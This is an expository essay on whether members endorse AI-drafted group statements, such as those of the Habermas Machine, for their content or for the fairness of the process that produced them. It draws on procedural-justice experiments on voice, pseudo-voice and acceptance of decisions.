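# Process versus content in why people accept AI-mediated group agreements

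## How an AI drafts a group agreement, and two reasons to accept it

An AI mediator takes in the views of a group's members and writes a text, called a group statement, meant to win their joint agreement. Developers usually judge the statement by endorsement, meaning the ratings, rankings or votes that members give in its favour. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with several thousand people in the United Kingdom, who on the whole preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

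Since the 1970s, psychologists and legal scholars studying courts and other institutions have found that people accept decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair, even when the decision goes against them. A member may therefore endorse a group statement because of what it contains, or because someone asked for her view and seemed to take it seriously, which makes endorsement harder to interpret as a measure.

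Suppose five people in Britain each write a private paragraph on whether to lower the voting age to 16. Three oppose the change and two support it. Ruth, one of the supporters, argues that sixteen-year-olds who work and pay tax deserve a say in how the government spends the money. An AI mediator takes the five paragraphs and writes a group statement that keeps the voting age for general elections at 18, mentions the argument about tax, and recommends a trial of voting at 16 in local elections. Four of the five, including Ruth, say they agree with it.

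Ruth's rating doesn't show why she gave it. She may have given it only because the local trial offers her part of what she wanted. But she also got to state her view and found her own argument in the text, so she might have rated a statement without the trial about the same.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

The voting-age question comes from the study. Tessler and colleagues modelled their procedure on what mediators call a caucus, in which the mediator meets each party privately and then makes a proposal to all of them. Groups usually had five members and worked through three questions in about an hour. For each question, members had five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words, and most gave both a position and a reason. Members did not talk to one another and saw the others' views only through the group statements.

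While the members wait, a language model with 70 billion parameters writes sixteen candidate statements. The researchers had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly. A second, much smaller model takes the question, one member's paragraph and one candidate, and outputs a number for how much that member is likely to agree with the candidate. Sorting the sixteen numbers gives a predicted ranking for that member. The system does this for every member, then counts the predicted rankings as ballots.

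The second model learned from rankings that earlier participants had made of real statements. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If a member's scores for statements A and B are r(A) and r(B), the probability that she prefers A is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. The model's only input about Ruth is what she wrote, and it has no information on whether she feels respected or ignored.

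The count uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. With five members, one candidate beats another if at least three of the predicted rankings place it higher, and a candidate that beats all the others wins. If the wins form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method picks the candidate with the strongest chains of wins. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote, which is useful when one language model has written all sixteen.

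In the main experiments the system repeated this routine to give members several statements to compare. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the website GreaterWrong, describes a version with four. The members rated and ranked the statements, and their actual rankings decided the winner under the same election rule. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winner. The system used the critiques, the original paragraphs and the first winner to write revised statements, which the members again rated and ranked. Finally, each member chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

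Members judged the statements in three ways. For endorsement, they answered "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. They also rated the quality of each argument, regardless of their own opinion, and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with each. The researchers told them that an algorithm had generated the statements.

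The endorsement question is about as direct a question on content as a survey can include, but the setting may still influence people's answers. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the rating screen of an earlier version of the system, which showed each member her own paragraph directly above the statement she was rating. This layout made it easy to check the statement against her own view, and it also reminded her that she had contributed.

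Tessler and colleagues suggest that users may endorse a statement because they believe it represents "the outcome of a fair deliberation process", and not because it matches their view entirely. One case they have in mind is lasting disagreement, where a group statement can describe the range of opinion without taking a side. Ruth can truthfully agree with the sentence "most of us want to keep the age at 18, and some of us do not" while still wanting 16. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), counts "meta-consensus" as a form of common ground, in which participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. The researchers offer both ideas as possibilities and do not estimate how much of the endorsement they explain.

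In surveys by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, participants said that most of the time they felt they had an impact on the final outcome. This evidence is ambiguous. Ruth could feel that way because the local trial appeared in the text, or because the system invited her to criticise a draft.

### Taking part, acknowledgement and accommodation

Members may endorse a statement because it moved toward what they wanted (the content explanation) or because someone asked them, listened and treated them fairly (the process explanation). Ruth's case combines three things that bear differently on these explanations.

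She took part by writing a paragraph and ranking the drafts. If she had written the same paragraph but the system had returned a text that kept the age at 18 and mentioned neither tax nor a trial, taking part would be the only one of the two reasons she had to accept it.

She also received acknowledgement, meaning the group statement mentions a member's view without changing what it commits the group to. In this variant, the statement keeps the voting age at 18 for every election and adds that some members think young taxpayers deserve a vote.

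Ruth also received accommodation, which means that the group's commitments in the statement move toward what a member wanted. She would have received only accommodation if she had written nothing and had come across a statement by five strangers that recommended the local trial and left out the point about tax.

The process explanation gains support if Ruth's endorsement stays high in the first variant, and the content explanation gains support if it stays high in the last. Acknowledgement is harder to classify. A researcher who compares texts might count it as content because it is a feature of the text, but it gives Ruth nothing she asked for. If it raises her rating, the likely reason is that she sees it as a sign that her paragraph was received and taken into account, which is a process reason. An experiment that compares a statement drafted from her paragraph with one drafted without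 it changes both acknowledgement and accommodation.

A session from the study's supplement, summarised in the explainer *Habermas Machine*, shows how hard it can be to tell the two reasons apart. The group discussed compulsory voting, in a variant of the procedure that compared four versions of the system. The winning first statement said that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had raised. By the end, four of the five members thought the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still dissented.

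For a supporter of compulsion, the passage on benefits is acknowledgement. The proposal on turnout is harder to classify, because it gives something to a member who wanted compulsion in order to raise turnout but nothing to one who thinks voting is a duty the law should enforce. Whether a text accommodates a member depends on what she wanted and why, and the paragraphs in the study, which averaged 65 words, may be too short to show this.

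A member can also change her mind. Participants rated their positions before and after the session, and some moved toward the rest of their group. If Ruth decides while reading that 18 is the right age after all, the statement suits her even though it is no closer to her original position. To measure accommodation, researchers therefore have to compare the statement with what she wanted at the start. They have to do the same for outcome favourability, the usual term in the older research for how far a decision gives a person what she wants.

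### Voice and control

The vocabulary for the process explanation comes from the study of legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker classified ways of settling a dispute by who controls the process and who controls the decision. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes process control in their scheme as the parties' ability to influence the presentation of evidence and arguments, and decision control as their ability to shape the final outcome directly. People who bargain with each other keep both. The parties in an adversarial trial keep process control but give up decision control, while parties before an inquisitor have neither. In mediation they give up some process control and keep decision control. Voice, the chance to state one's view before or after a decision is made, is a modest form of process control.

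The Habermas Machine is mediation only in a loose sense. Ruth has voice twice, in her paragraph and in her critique, but she cannot answer another member or change the question. Her decision control is limited to casting one of five ballots on drafts that a simulated election has already filtered. A party to an ordinary mediation can refuse to sign, but if Ruth gives the winning draft a low rating, it still wins. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design reduces human participation to generating and evaluating opinions, alone and in private. Any effect of process on endorsement in this system has to come from this limited participation.

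Ruth may value voice for instrumental reasons, because it may get her a better outcome, or for non-instrumental ones, for instance because being invited to speak marks her as someone whose opinion counts. MacCoun credits the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind with evidence that people care about voice, dignity and respect for relational and symbolic reasons, either instead of instrumental reasons or in addition to them. In a New Jersey arbitration programme for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving costs. Such ratings are weak evidence on their own, because people do not always know or admit their motives. If Ruth learned that her paragraph had changed nothing, she would no longer have an instrumental reason to value it, but she might still value it for non-instrumental reasons.

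Writers often confuse two findings with similar names. The voice effect is that people judge a procedure fairer when they had a voice in it. The fair process effect is that people accept an outcome more readily when they think the procedure was fair. Together they give the process explanation a mechanism, in which voice makes the procedure seem fairer and that perceived fairness makes the outcome easier to accept.

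Laboratory experiments have produced both effects, but the closest parallel to endorsing a draft may come from American federal courts. Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park, whose 1993 study MacCoun describes, pooled data from nine states on litigants who had gone through mandatory arbitration and could reject the award and go to trial. Their decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised path coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). These are associations, not experimental results, and a litigant who resents an award for reasons other than its size may also rate the hearing as less fair. But unlike participants rating a group statement, these litigants had money at stake.

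### Endorsement as the test of a mediator

Acceptance based on process can be useful, because a group that has to act needs its minority to go along with some decisions the minority would not have made. But this kind of acceptance is evidence about the procedure, and developers who report endorsement mostly want to claim that the text captures what the group shares.

The difference between the two claims matters most when the statement is used outside the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that a deliberation meant to inform policy may affect far more people than took part in it. If Ruth endorsed the statement because of the local trial, other people with her views have the same reason to endorse it. If she endorsed it because she had her say, they have no such reason, and an organiser who tells them that 80 per cent of participants agreed is promising too much. This matters more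 at larger scales. In the same essay, the researchers imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would first find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in a cluster, then among the ten clusters. Residents would rate a final statement drafted from the clusters' statements, which the system had drafted from the tables' statements. A resident's own argument will seldom have survived to be acknowledged, so having taken part may be her main connection to the result.

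When members accept a statement because of the process that produced it, their acceptance also depends on their beliefs about that process, which may be wrong. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*, summarised by the philosophy research group MINT Lab (2025), that participants' trust in the Habermas Machine may stem from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method or the tuning of the model. Learning that an algorithm wrote the statement could raise endorsement among people who think algorithms are objective and lower it among people who distrust them, without any change in the statement's wording.

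Another difficulty arises when developers select texts for endorsement as well as measuring it. Acknowledging a minority leaves the group's commitments where they were, whereas accommodating it requires the majority to give something up. If a courteous mention wins Ruth's agreement as reliably as the local trial would, the majority's predicted rankings will favour the draft with the mention, and Ruth's will not count against it. That draft will then win the simulated election, although nobody set out to give her words in place of a concession. Tessler, Evans and colleagues found the statements for small groups informative, but they warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland texts of little substance. A critique in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, raises the question of whether the system merely helps people find "a linguistic compromise"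 and leaves the underlying tensions alone. Two decades earlier, MacCoun had drawn a similar warning from the research on courts, that people who value voice and respect for their own sake are open to manipulation by anyone who can easily supply them.

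## Laboratory experiments on having a say

MacCoun's warning about manipulation assumes that people value voice even when it doesn't improve their outcome. This is hard to test in real courts and workplaces, because people who already trust an authority may both speak up more and think better of its decisions. In a laboratory, experimenters can randomly assign voice and give everyone the same outcome, so any systematic difference in ratings must come from the procedure.

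Thibaut and Walker, whose book *Procedural Justice* (1975) started this line of research, worked mainly with college students and simulated disputes. In one study that MacCoun describes, they asked American students to imagine a conflict and several ways of settling it. In one, a neutral investigator decided the matter, and in another, a third party decided after hearing an advocate for each side. The descriptions left out words such as "lawyer" and "judge", so students could not simply pick the court system they knew. A strong majority still judged the version with advocates fairest, and later studies found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial.

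Thibaut and Walker argued that people prefer advocates for instrumental reasons, because process control lets a person who cannot decide her own case improve her chances of a good outcome. But people would have the same preference if they simply liked to have their story told, and studies using imagined disputes could not distinguish between the two explanations.

The psychologist Robert Folger named the finding, taking the word "voice" from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had used it for complaining to an organisation rather than leaving it. In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), Folger studied people who received unfair pay, and varied both whether they could express a view on it and whether the pay improved over time. Later experimenters kept his basic comparison between a group with voice and a "mute" group, which lets them change the procedure while keeping the outcome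 equally favourable.

### Voice before the decision and after it

The experiment in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) did most to separate instrumental from non-instrumental reasons for wanting a say. The experimenter set a goal for 179 undergraduates to work towards. One group gave opinions on the goal before it was set, another only afterwards, and the rest had no chance to comment. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

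Students who had a say early rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who had a say late and then those who had none. Relevant information also raised the ratings. Students who had a say felt more in control, but this feeling accounted for only part of the rise in perceived fairness.

The group with late voice is critical because an opinion about a goal that the experimenter has already fixed cannot improve the goal. If people valued voice only as a means to a better outcome, late voice should have done no more for fairness than silence. In Ruth's case, the organisers would publish the final group statement on the voting age and then ask for her paragraph. The total effect of early voice on fairness splits into two steps:

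(early − none) = (early − late) + (late − none).

On the simplest reading, the change from late to early voice measures the value of possible influence, and the change from no voice to late voice measures everything else people like about having a say. Both changes were positive, so Lind, Kanfer and Earley concluded that instrumental and non-instrumental concerns both matter.

This arithmetic depends on two assumptions. One is that people with late voice believe the decision is final. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites evidence from Shapiro and Brett that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect their outcome. If so, some of the benefit of late voice is instrumental. The other assumption is that late voice differs from early voice only in its chance of influence. Asking for an opinion after the decision may also seem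 rude, and the drop from early to late voice would then include a reaction to the rudeness. The first problem would overstate the non-instrumental share and the second would understate it, so the experiment is better evidence that both motives exist than of their proportions.

How differently people react to early and late voice also depends on the leader. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments that varied both the timing of voice and the confidence of the leader who granted it. Late voice produced more negative emotion and more willingness to withdraw than early voice when the leader was confident, but not when the leader was hesitant. The researchers had predicted that people would value voice for instrumental reasons only under a confident leader.

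### Hope of a better outcome, self-expression and standing

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these results. The instrumental account is that having a say raises people's hopes of a good outcome, and they see a procedure as fair when it seems likely to help them. The self-expression account is that people find it satisfying to express their views, whatever the outcome.

The third is Lind and Tyler's relational account. People depend on groups for much of what they need, but a group can neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), people call a procedure fair when it reassures them that the group will not exclude them or treat them as second-class members. In MacCoun's summary, people attend to whether the procedure is neutral, whether they can trust the third party who runs it, and whether they are treated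 with the politeness and respect that confirm their standing. An authority who asks for a person's view confirms her standing, and can do so even after the decision.

The relational account predicts that procedures matter more to people when group membership matters more to them. MacCoun lists several findings that fit this prediction. Fair treatment has a larger effect when experimenters draw attention to people's status, when people feel included in the group, when they score high on a scale of the need to belong, and when the authority belongs to their own group. The effect is weaker among people who identify strongly with a subgroup and weakly with the larger group. This limits the hope that voice will reconcile a divided group, since the members who feel least attached to the whole may be the hardest to bring to agreement.

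Hildreth and colleagues noticed that researchers had argued about the instrumental account for decades without running its most obvious test, which is to give some people voice and then ask them, before they learn the result, how well they expect to do. In their first study, 129 students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box. The experimenter promised $5 each to the half whom a judge found more creative, and said that participants normally explain why their ideas should count as creative. Students in the voice group wrote this explanation. The experimenter told the others that their session would skip that step, and asked them to write about their home town instead.

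Half the students would win whatever anyone wrote, so giving everyone voice could not improve everyone's chances. Students with voice still expected to do about 0.6 standard deviations better than students without it. People often forget that an advantage doesn't help them if their rivals have it too. Hildreth and colleagues compare the result with an experiment by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, whose participants thought they had a 70 per cent chance of beating a fellow student at a quiz on television sitcoms, but a 6 per cent chance at one on the native plants of the Amazon.

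Voice also made the procedure seem modestly fairer, with average ratings of 6.88 with voice and 6.48 without it on an eight-point scale, a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Voice raised students' hopes of winning, as the instrumental account predicts, but those hopes did not explain the higher fairness ratings, because students who expected to win did not rate the procedure as fairer (the correlation was 0.035).

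In a second study with 355 participants, the researchers added a group who wrote about their home town and were not told that anyone could explain their ideas. They also asked participants how much the experimenter valued and cared about them, to measure the standing that the relational account describes. The averages were as follows.

| | Voice | No voice, never mentioned | No voice, openly refused |
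|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of winning (standardised) | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Feeling valued (1–8) | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
| Fairness of the procedure (1–8) | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| General reactions after the result (1–8) | 6.02 | 5.77 | 5.70 |

Feeling valued statistically explained the effect of voice on fairness, but only when people given a say were compared with people whom the experimenter had openly refused one. When they were compared with people who had never heard of the opportunity, neither hope nor feeling valued explained the effect, which was itself small and uncertain. Much of the apparent benefit of voice may therefore be the harm of an open refusal. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that people who had no reason to expect a say did not miss it, and that not being offered one would hurt more when people expect it. Participants in a deliberation presumably expect a say,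 while members of the public who only read the resulting group statement probably do not.

The support for the relational account is weaker than it appears from the statistics. The experimenters assigned voice at random, but they measured how valued people felt without manipulating it, and they did so in the same session as the fairness ratings, with similar questions. The two ratings correlated at 0.67. Someone who thinks the session was fair may conclude that the experimenter cares about her, so perceived fairness could cause the feeling of being valued rather than result from it.

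The second study also allows a direct comparison of process and outcome, because the researchers chose the winners at random. Winners' general reactions averaged 6.17 and losers' 5.51, a gap of 0.66 points. Voice added 0.32 points compared with openly refusing it and 0.25 compared with not mentioning it. Winning therefore raised people's opinion of the experiment at least twice as much as voice did, even though it brought only a chance at one of ten $50 gift certificates. A larger prize or a more meaningful kind of voice would change this ratio. The questions were about liking the experimenter and enjoying the session, so they measure whether people left in a good mood, not whether they accepted the judge's verdict.

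*Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000), a master's thesis at Rice University, reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This counts against self-expression as the explanation for the effect of having a say, because people who spoke should then have benefited more than people who could have spoken but stayed silent. *Disentangling the effects of voice* (Avery and Quiñones, 2002) reports a simulation in which 102 students designed an orientation week. Students who believed they had more opportunity to speak gave higher fairness ratings, even after controlling for their actual opportunity. In this study, the effect of speaking depended on whether the student thought it could make a difference. The lowest ratings came from students who had no official opportunity to speak, saw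 little chance to do so, and spoke a great deal anyway without effect.

Of the three accounts, self-expression has the weakest support from these experiments, at least on its own. Avery's results suggest that what members believe about their opportunity to have a say matters more than how much they write. In AI mediation, asking members for longer paragraphs or another round of critiques may therefore do little to make them endorse a group statement, and may do harm if they come to think the extra writing is pointless.

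### When voice loses its effect or backfires

Tyler (1987), in *Conditions Leading to Value-Expressive Effects in Judgments of Procedural Justice*, interviewed people about their dealings with the police and the courts to study when voice makes a procedure seem fairer to people who have no control over the decision. The one condition he found necessary was that they believed the authority considered what they said. This belief is close to what the later literature calls feeling heard, a person's own report that someone listened to her view and took it seriously.

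Consideration differs from influence, since a judge can weigh an argument carefully and reject it, and the person who made it may still think the hearing fair. This makes the result for late voice harder to explain, because the experimenter had already set the goal and could listen to the students' opinions but no longer weigh them in setting it. Perhaps the students took the invitation to speak as a sufficient sign that the experimenter was interested in them. Tyler's own evidence is correlational, so people who liked the outcome may have decided afterwards that the authority must have listened.

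Folger also found a frustration effect, in which people who have voice and still receive a bad outcome can react more negatively than people who never had voice. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity*, Folger and colleagues (1979) linked this reaction to peers' opinions. Voice could lose its benefit when participants learned that a peer also considered the outcome unfair. People with voice may give the authority the benefit of the doubt until they hear a peer complain.

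Disappointed hopes alone do not seem enough to produce such frustration. The creativity contest raised participants' hopes and chose losers at random, but the effect of voice did not differ reliably between winners and losers, and losers with voice did not turn against the experimenter. Participants had no obvious reason to blame the judge, and they did not hear other losers complain. Similarly, members of a group that uses the Habermas Machine do not talk to one another, so a member who thinks the statement ignores her is unlikely to discover that someone else thinks so too. Endorsement in such a group may therefore be higher than it would be after an open discussion of the same text.

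Managers sometimes ask for employees' opinions with no intention of using them. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012), in *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, call this pseudo-voice. They surveyed employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation and found that people who thought their managers would disregard their input spoke up less, and that speaking up less was associated with more conflict within the work group. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, as employees in a quarrelsome team may also become cynical about their managers. If pseudo-voice does lead to conflict between colleagues, a manager who looks only at satisfaction with the consultation would miss part of the harm.

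In these cases, people react to what they believe about the listener. They may give a listener who hides her insincerity well the same fairness ratings as a sincere one, and they may blame a sincere listener for a decision she could not change.

The effect of voice also depends on the outcome. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) argue that researchers must study procedure and outcome together, because the effect of each depends on the level of the other. In their account, a fair procedure matters most when the outcome is bad, since people who get what they want have little reason to examine how they got it. The creativity contest did not clearly reproduce this pattern either. If the pattern holds for AI mediation, process would matter most in determining whether members in the minority endorse the agreement.

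A fair process may not lead people to accept an outcome that violates their moral convictions. MacCoun describes an experiment by Skitka and Houston in which a trial's fairness affected participants' view of the verdict when the case was ambiguous. When participants had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they considered a conviction unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. A group member who thinks the group's statement endorses a clear moral wrong may likewise be unmoved by a good process. MacCoun adds that it is unclear how far this finding applies, because litigants also hold strong views about the right verdict in their own cases and still respond to fair treatment.

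### Experiments that observe behaviour

Participants lose nothing by giving a rating, and they may want to be polite. Economists have studied related questions with games in which people's choices earn or lose them money. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, asked whether people respond differently to a rule when they have voted for it than when someone imposes it on them.

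The participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new random partner from the group in each round. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 60 and left the other with 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the partner did. After ten rounds, the group voted on a fine that cut a lone defector's earnings from 60 points to 48. The computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it did not count them, it imposed or withheld the fine at random. It told the players whether the fine applied and whether their votes had decided this, and they played ten more rounds.

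A simple comparison between groups that voted for the fine and groups that had it imposed would be misleading. Groups that choose a fine probably contain more people who like to cooperate, and those people might cooperate more under any fine. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared players who had cast the same vote. With c for cooperation and v for a player's own vote, the quantity of interest is

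E(c | fine chosen by vote, v) − E(c | fine imposed, v).

The computer formed the groups at random and chose at random whether to count the votes. Among players who voted the same way, whether a player's group chose the fine was therefore unrelated to what kind of person she was, so any remaining difference comes from how the rule came about. The fine increased cooperation by 40 per cent more when the players had voted for it than when the computer had imposed it.

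Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether the vote worked by giving players information about one another, and found that this did not account for the effect. Such information could have mattered because cooperating is still a risk under the fine. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 50q + 10(1 − q) on average and defecting earns 48q + 40(1 − q), so cooperating earns more only if q is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. A player who knows that her group chose the fine may infer that the others want to cooperate, while a player who knows only that the computer imposed it cannot. A vote might still make cooperation the obvious thing for players to expect from one another, even if they learn nothing new about each other's wishes.

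A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, removes the selection problem differently, weighting the behaviour of each type of voter by that type's share of the whole population. This method confirms the result in the data from 2010. But the paper found no such effect in a new experiment, where participants worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If people simply valued having chosen a rule, they should have worked harder under a chosen rule here too. The contrast suggests that a vote matters mainly when people have to rely on one another, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

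This limits how well the voting result can explain endorsement. A member who rates a group statement does not need to predict what the other four will do. The result may be more relevant if the group later has to act on the statement, such as by keeping to an agreement about shared costs. A vote also gives people a share of decision control, which is more than voice, so even a large effect of voting would not show that being consulted is enough.

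Corgnet and Hernán-González (2014), in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, studied consultation without a vote. They paired participants as a principal (the manager) and an agent (the worker). The agent started with 12 points and the principal with 2, and each point was worth $1.50. At the end of the game, the agent could transfer points to the principal, who received two for every point transferred. Before that, each privately chose a preferred rule from five that set how much a transfer would cost the agent. The principal could pay a small fee to see the agent's choice, and then decided which rule to use.

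In the working paper that preceded the article, Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011) report results for 93 pairs. Just over half of the principals did not consult the agent, 24.5 per cent consulted and then ignored the agent's choice, and 22.5 per cent consulted and followed it. Agents who were never consulted transferred 28 per cent less than agents whose choice was followed. Agents who were consulted and then ignored transferred 46 per cent less than agents whose choice was followed, and about a quarter less than those never consulted. Consultation alone made no difference on average. Agents transferred an average of $3.48 when consulted and $3.37 when not.

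The principals themselves decided whom to consult and whom to ignore, which matters because people often cite figures like these to warn against sham consultation. Most agents (63 per cent) chose the rule that made small transfers cheapest, while the most popular choice among principals (48 per cent) was the rule that made medium transfers cheapest. Among agents whom the principal did not consult, those who preferred the medium-transfer rule sent $5.55 on average, and those who preferred the small-transfer rule sent $2.48. Principals were also more likely to follow a choice that seemed close to their own. The agents who got their way therefore probably included more people who had planned to be generous from the start than the ignored agents did.

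Corgnet and Hernán-González recorded the agents' first choices partly to allow for such differences. But comparing followed with ignored agents still mixes two causes, because the followed agents had both voice and the rule they wanted. Comparing ignored with unasked agents comes closer to testing voice, because the principal's own preference decided the rule in both cases. This comparison suggests a frustration effect in behaviour, though its size is uncertain.

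Of the principals who ignored the agent's choice, 60 per cent said their own rule was better, because it was fairer or would lead to larger payoffs. Only 4 per cent of principals said they wanted to keep control. Most principals also recognised that following the agent would have produced goodwill or larger transfers. They had asked for the agent's choice without a firm plan to ignore it, and then found they preferred their own idea. An agent cannot easily tell this apart from pseudo-voice, in which the principal never meant to listen.

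### From an allocation to a shared text

The evidence is fairly reassuring on the common objection that students with little at stake in a laboratory behave unlike citizens or employees. According to MacCoun, a meta-analysis of 190 studies of procedural justice first seemed to show large differences between laboratory and field results, but these came from a statistical error. Another meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.64 between ratings of fair procedure and fair outcome. People who like how an authority decided usually like what it decided, so experiments that fix one and vary the other are still needed.

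The kind of outcome studied is a more serious obstacle to applying this research to AI mediators. In the classic experiments, an authority makes a single decision, such as setting a goal or awarding a prize. Participants rate the procedure or the person in charge, but they aren't asked to endorse the decision as their own position. A student can therefore call a procedure fair while disagreeing entirely with the result. Endorsing a group statement is closer to agreeing with it, so a polite process may affect endorsement less than it affects ratings of fairness.

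A goal or a prize doesn't include anything participants said, so the experimenters could vary whether people had a say while keeping the outcome the same. An AI mediator's statement would change if one person's contribution were left out, so to repeat the experiment, researchers would have to show the same statement to people who had contributed to it and people who had not.

Participants in the classic experiments also had to guess from the experimenter's manner whether anyone had considered their views, because those views left no trace. Ruth, by contrast, can look for her argument about tax in the statement. If it is missing, she has a reason to think that nobody listened, even if she would have given the benefit of the doubt to an authority that said nothing.

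## Surveys and field studies of political decisions

Participants in the laboratory experiments seldom had strong views on the goal or the prize beforehand. People often do have strong views on questions such as the voting age, and any decision will leave some of them on the losing side. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that acceptance of such decisions depends far more on the outcome than on the procedure. This is partly a response to MacCoun's warning that people are easy to manipulate because they like fair procedures. If a government gains little acceptance by changing how it decides, it would also gain little by faking a fair process.

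Earlier research could not settle whether fair procedures lead people to accept decisions, because few studies had measured acceptance. A 2009 review of 500 journal articles on procedural fairness found only 52 that reported experiments changing the procedure itself, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Most of the research also concerned decisions about one person, such as a court case or a building permit. The psychologists Leung, Tong and Lind had suggested that procedures might matter less when a decision affects many people at once, as a tax rise does. A group statement on the voting age is closer to a tax rise than to a decision about one person.

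### Changing who decides

Esaiasson and colleagues report 27 experimental comparisons from twelve rounds of data collection in Sweden. Eighteen of the comparisons used vignettes. Participants read about a proposal, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, and stated whether they supported it. They then read what the decision was and who had made it: citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert administrators. Some vignettes instead varied a detail, such as the turnout at the election or whether citizens voted in secret. Most participants were high school students, but the researchers also recruited teachers, political science students and travellers at Gothenburg's central station.

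The other nine comparisons took place in high school classes and used real money. The researchers gave classes about $290 each, on average, and asked them to choose between donating the money to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. Each class usually discussed the choice for about twenty minutes and then decided by a procedure the researchers had picked at random.

Everyone rated how fair things had been when the decision was made, and answered the question "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?" The researchers then split each influence on acceptance into a part that runs through perceived fairness and a part that does not:

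effect of procedure = A × B + E

effect of outcome = C × B + D

A is how much a better procedure changes perceived fairness, and C is how much getting the preferred outcome changes it. B is the strength of the link from perceived fairness to acceptance. E is the direct effect of procedure on acceptance, and D is the direct effect of outcome.

A final experiment, which the researchers ran as a check on the other 27, shows the sums at work. They asked 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel about a local ban on begging, a controversial proposal in Sweden at the time. Participants read that either a referendum or the municipal council had decided. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

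procedure: 0.123 × 0.467 − 0.034 ≈ 0.02

outcome: 0.258 × 0.467 + 0.295 ≈ 0.42

On the original seven-point scale, getting the decision they preferred raised people's acceptance by about two and a half points. Holding a referendum raised it by about a seventh of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People thought the referendum was fairer, but that did little to increase their acceptance of its result.

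The table gives this experiment and five of the main comparisons.

| Change in procedure | Issue | People | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of outcome on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of experts | Religious symbols (vignette, adults) | 312 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Referendum instead of elected politicians | Religious symbols (vignette, adults) | 299 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Discussion before experts decide | Charity or party (real money) | 118 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
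| Discussion before a direct vote | Charity or party (real money) | 96 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Neutral organiser instead of one who forces a second vote | Charity or party (real money) | 210 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum instead of elected politicians | Ban on begging (vignette, national sample) | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Across the 27 main comparisons in Esaiasson and colleagues' results, the effect of outcome averages 0.33 and the effect of procedure averages 0.04. The outcome effect is statistically significant in all 27, and the procedural effect in seven. Many of these comparisons share participants, so they amount to fewer than 27 independent tests. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong as the procedural effect, which understates the gap.

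Most of the comparisons changed more than voice. A referendum also gives citizens control over the decision, and even that changed acceptance only slightly. Two classroom comparisons tested voice alone by allowing or forbidding discussion before the decision. When experts decided, discussion made the procedure seem fairer but did not detectably raise acceptance. When the class voted directly, discussion did not even make the procedure seem fairer, perhaps because the students already had a say through their votes. Both samples were small, so neither result rules out an increase in acceptance of about 0.1. The largest procedural effect in the classrooms occurred when the experimenters abused the procedure by siding with the losing option and making the class vote again.

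Vignettes may exaggerate how much people mind losing. When students only imagined choosing between charity and a party, getting their way raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53 in two comparisons. In classes that decided about real money, the effect averaged 0.21. These students had usually discussed the choice with classmates they would still see every day, which may have made losing easier to accept. But the effect of procedure was no larger in these classes, averaging 0.02.

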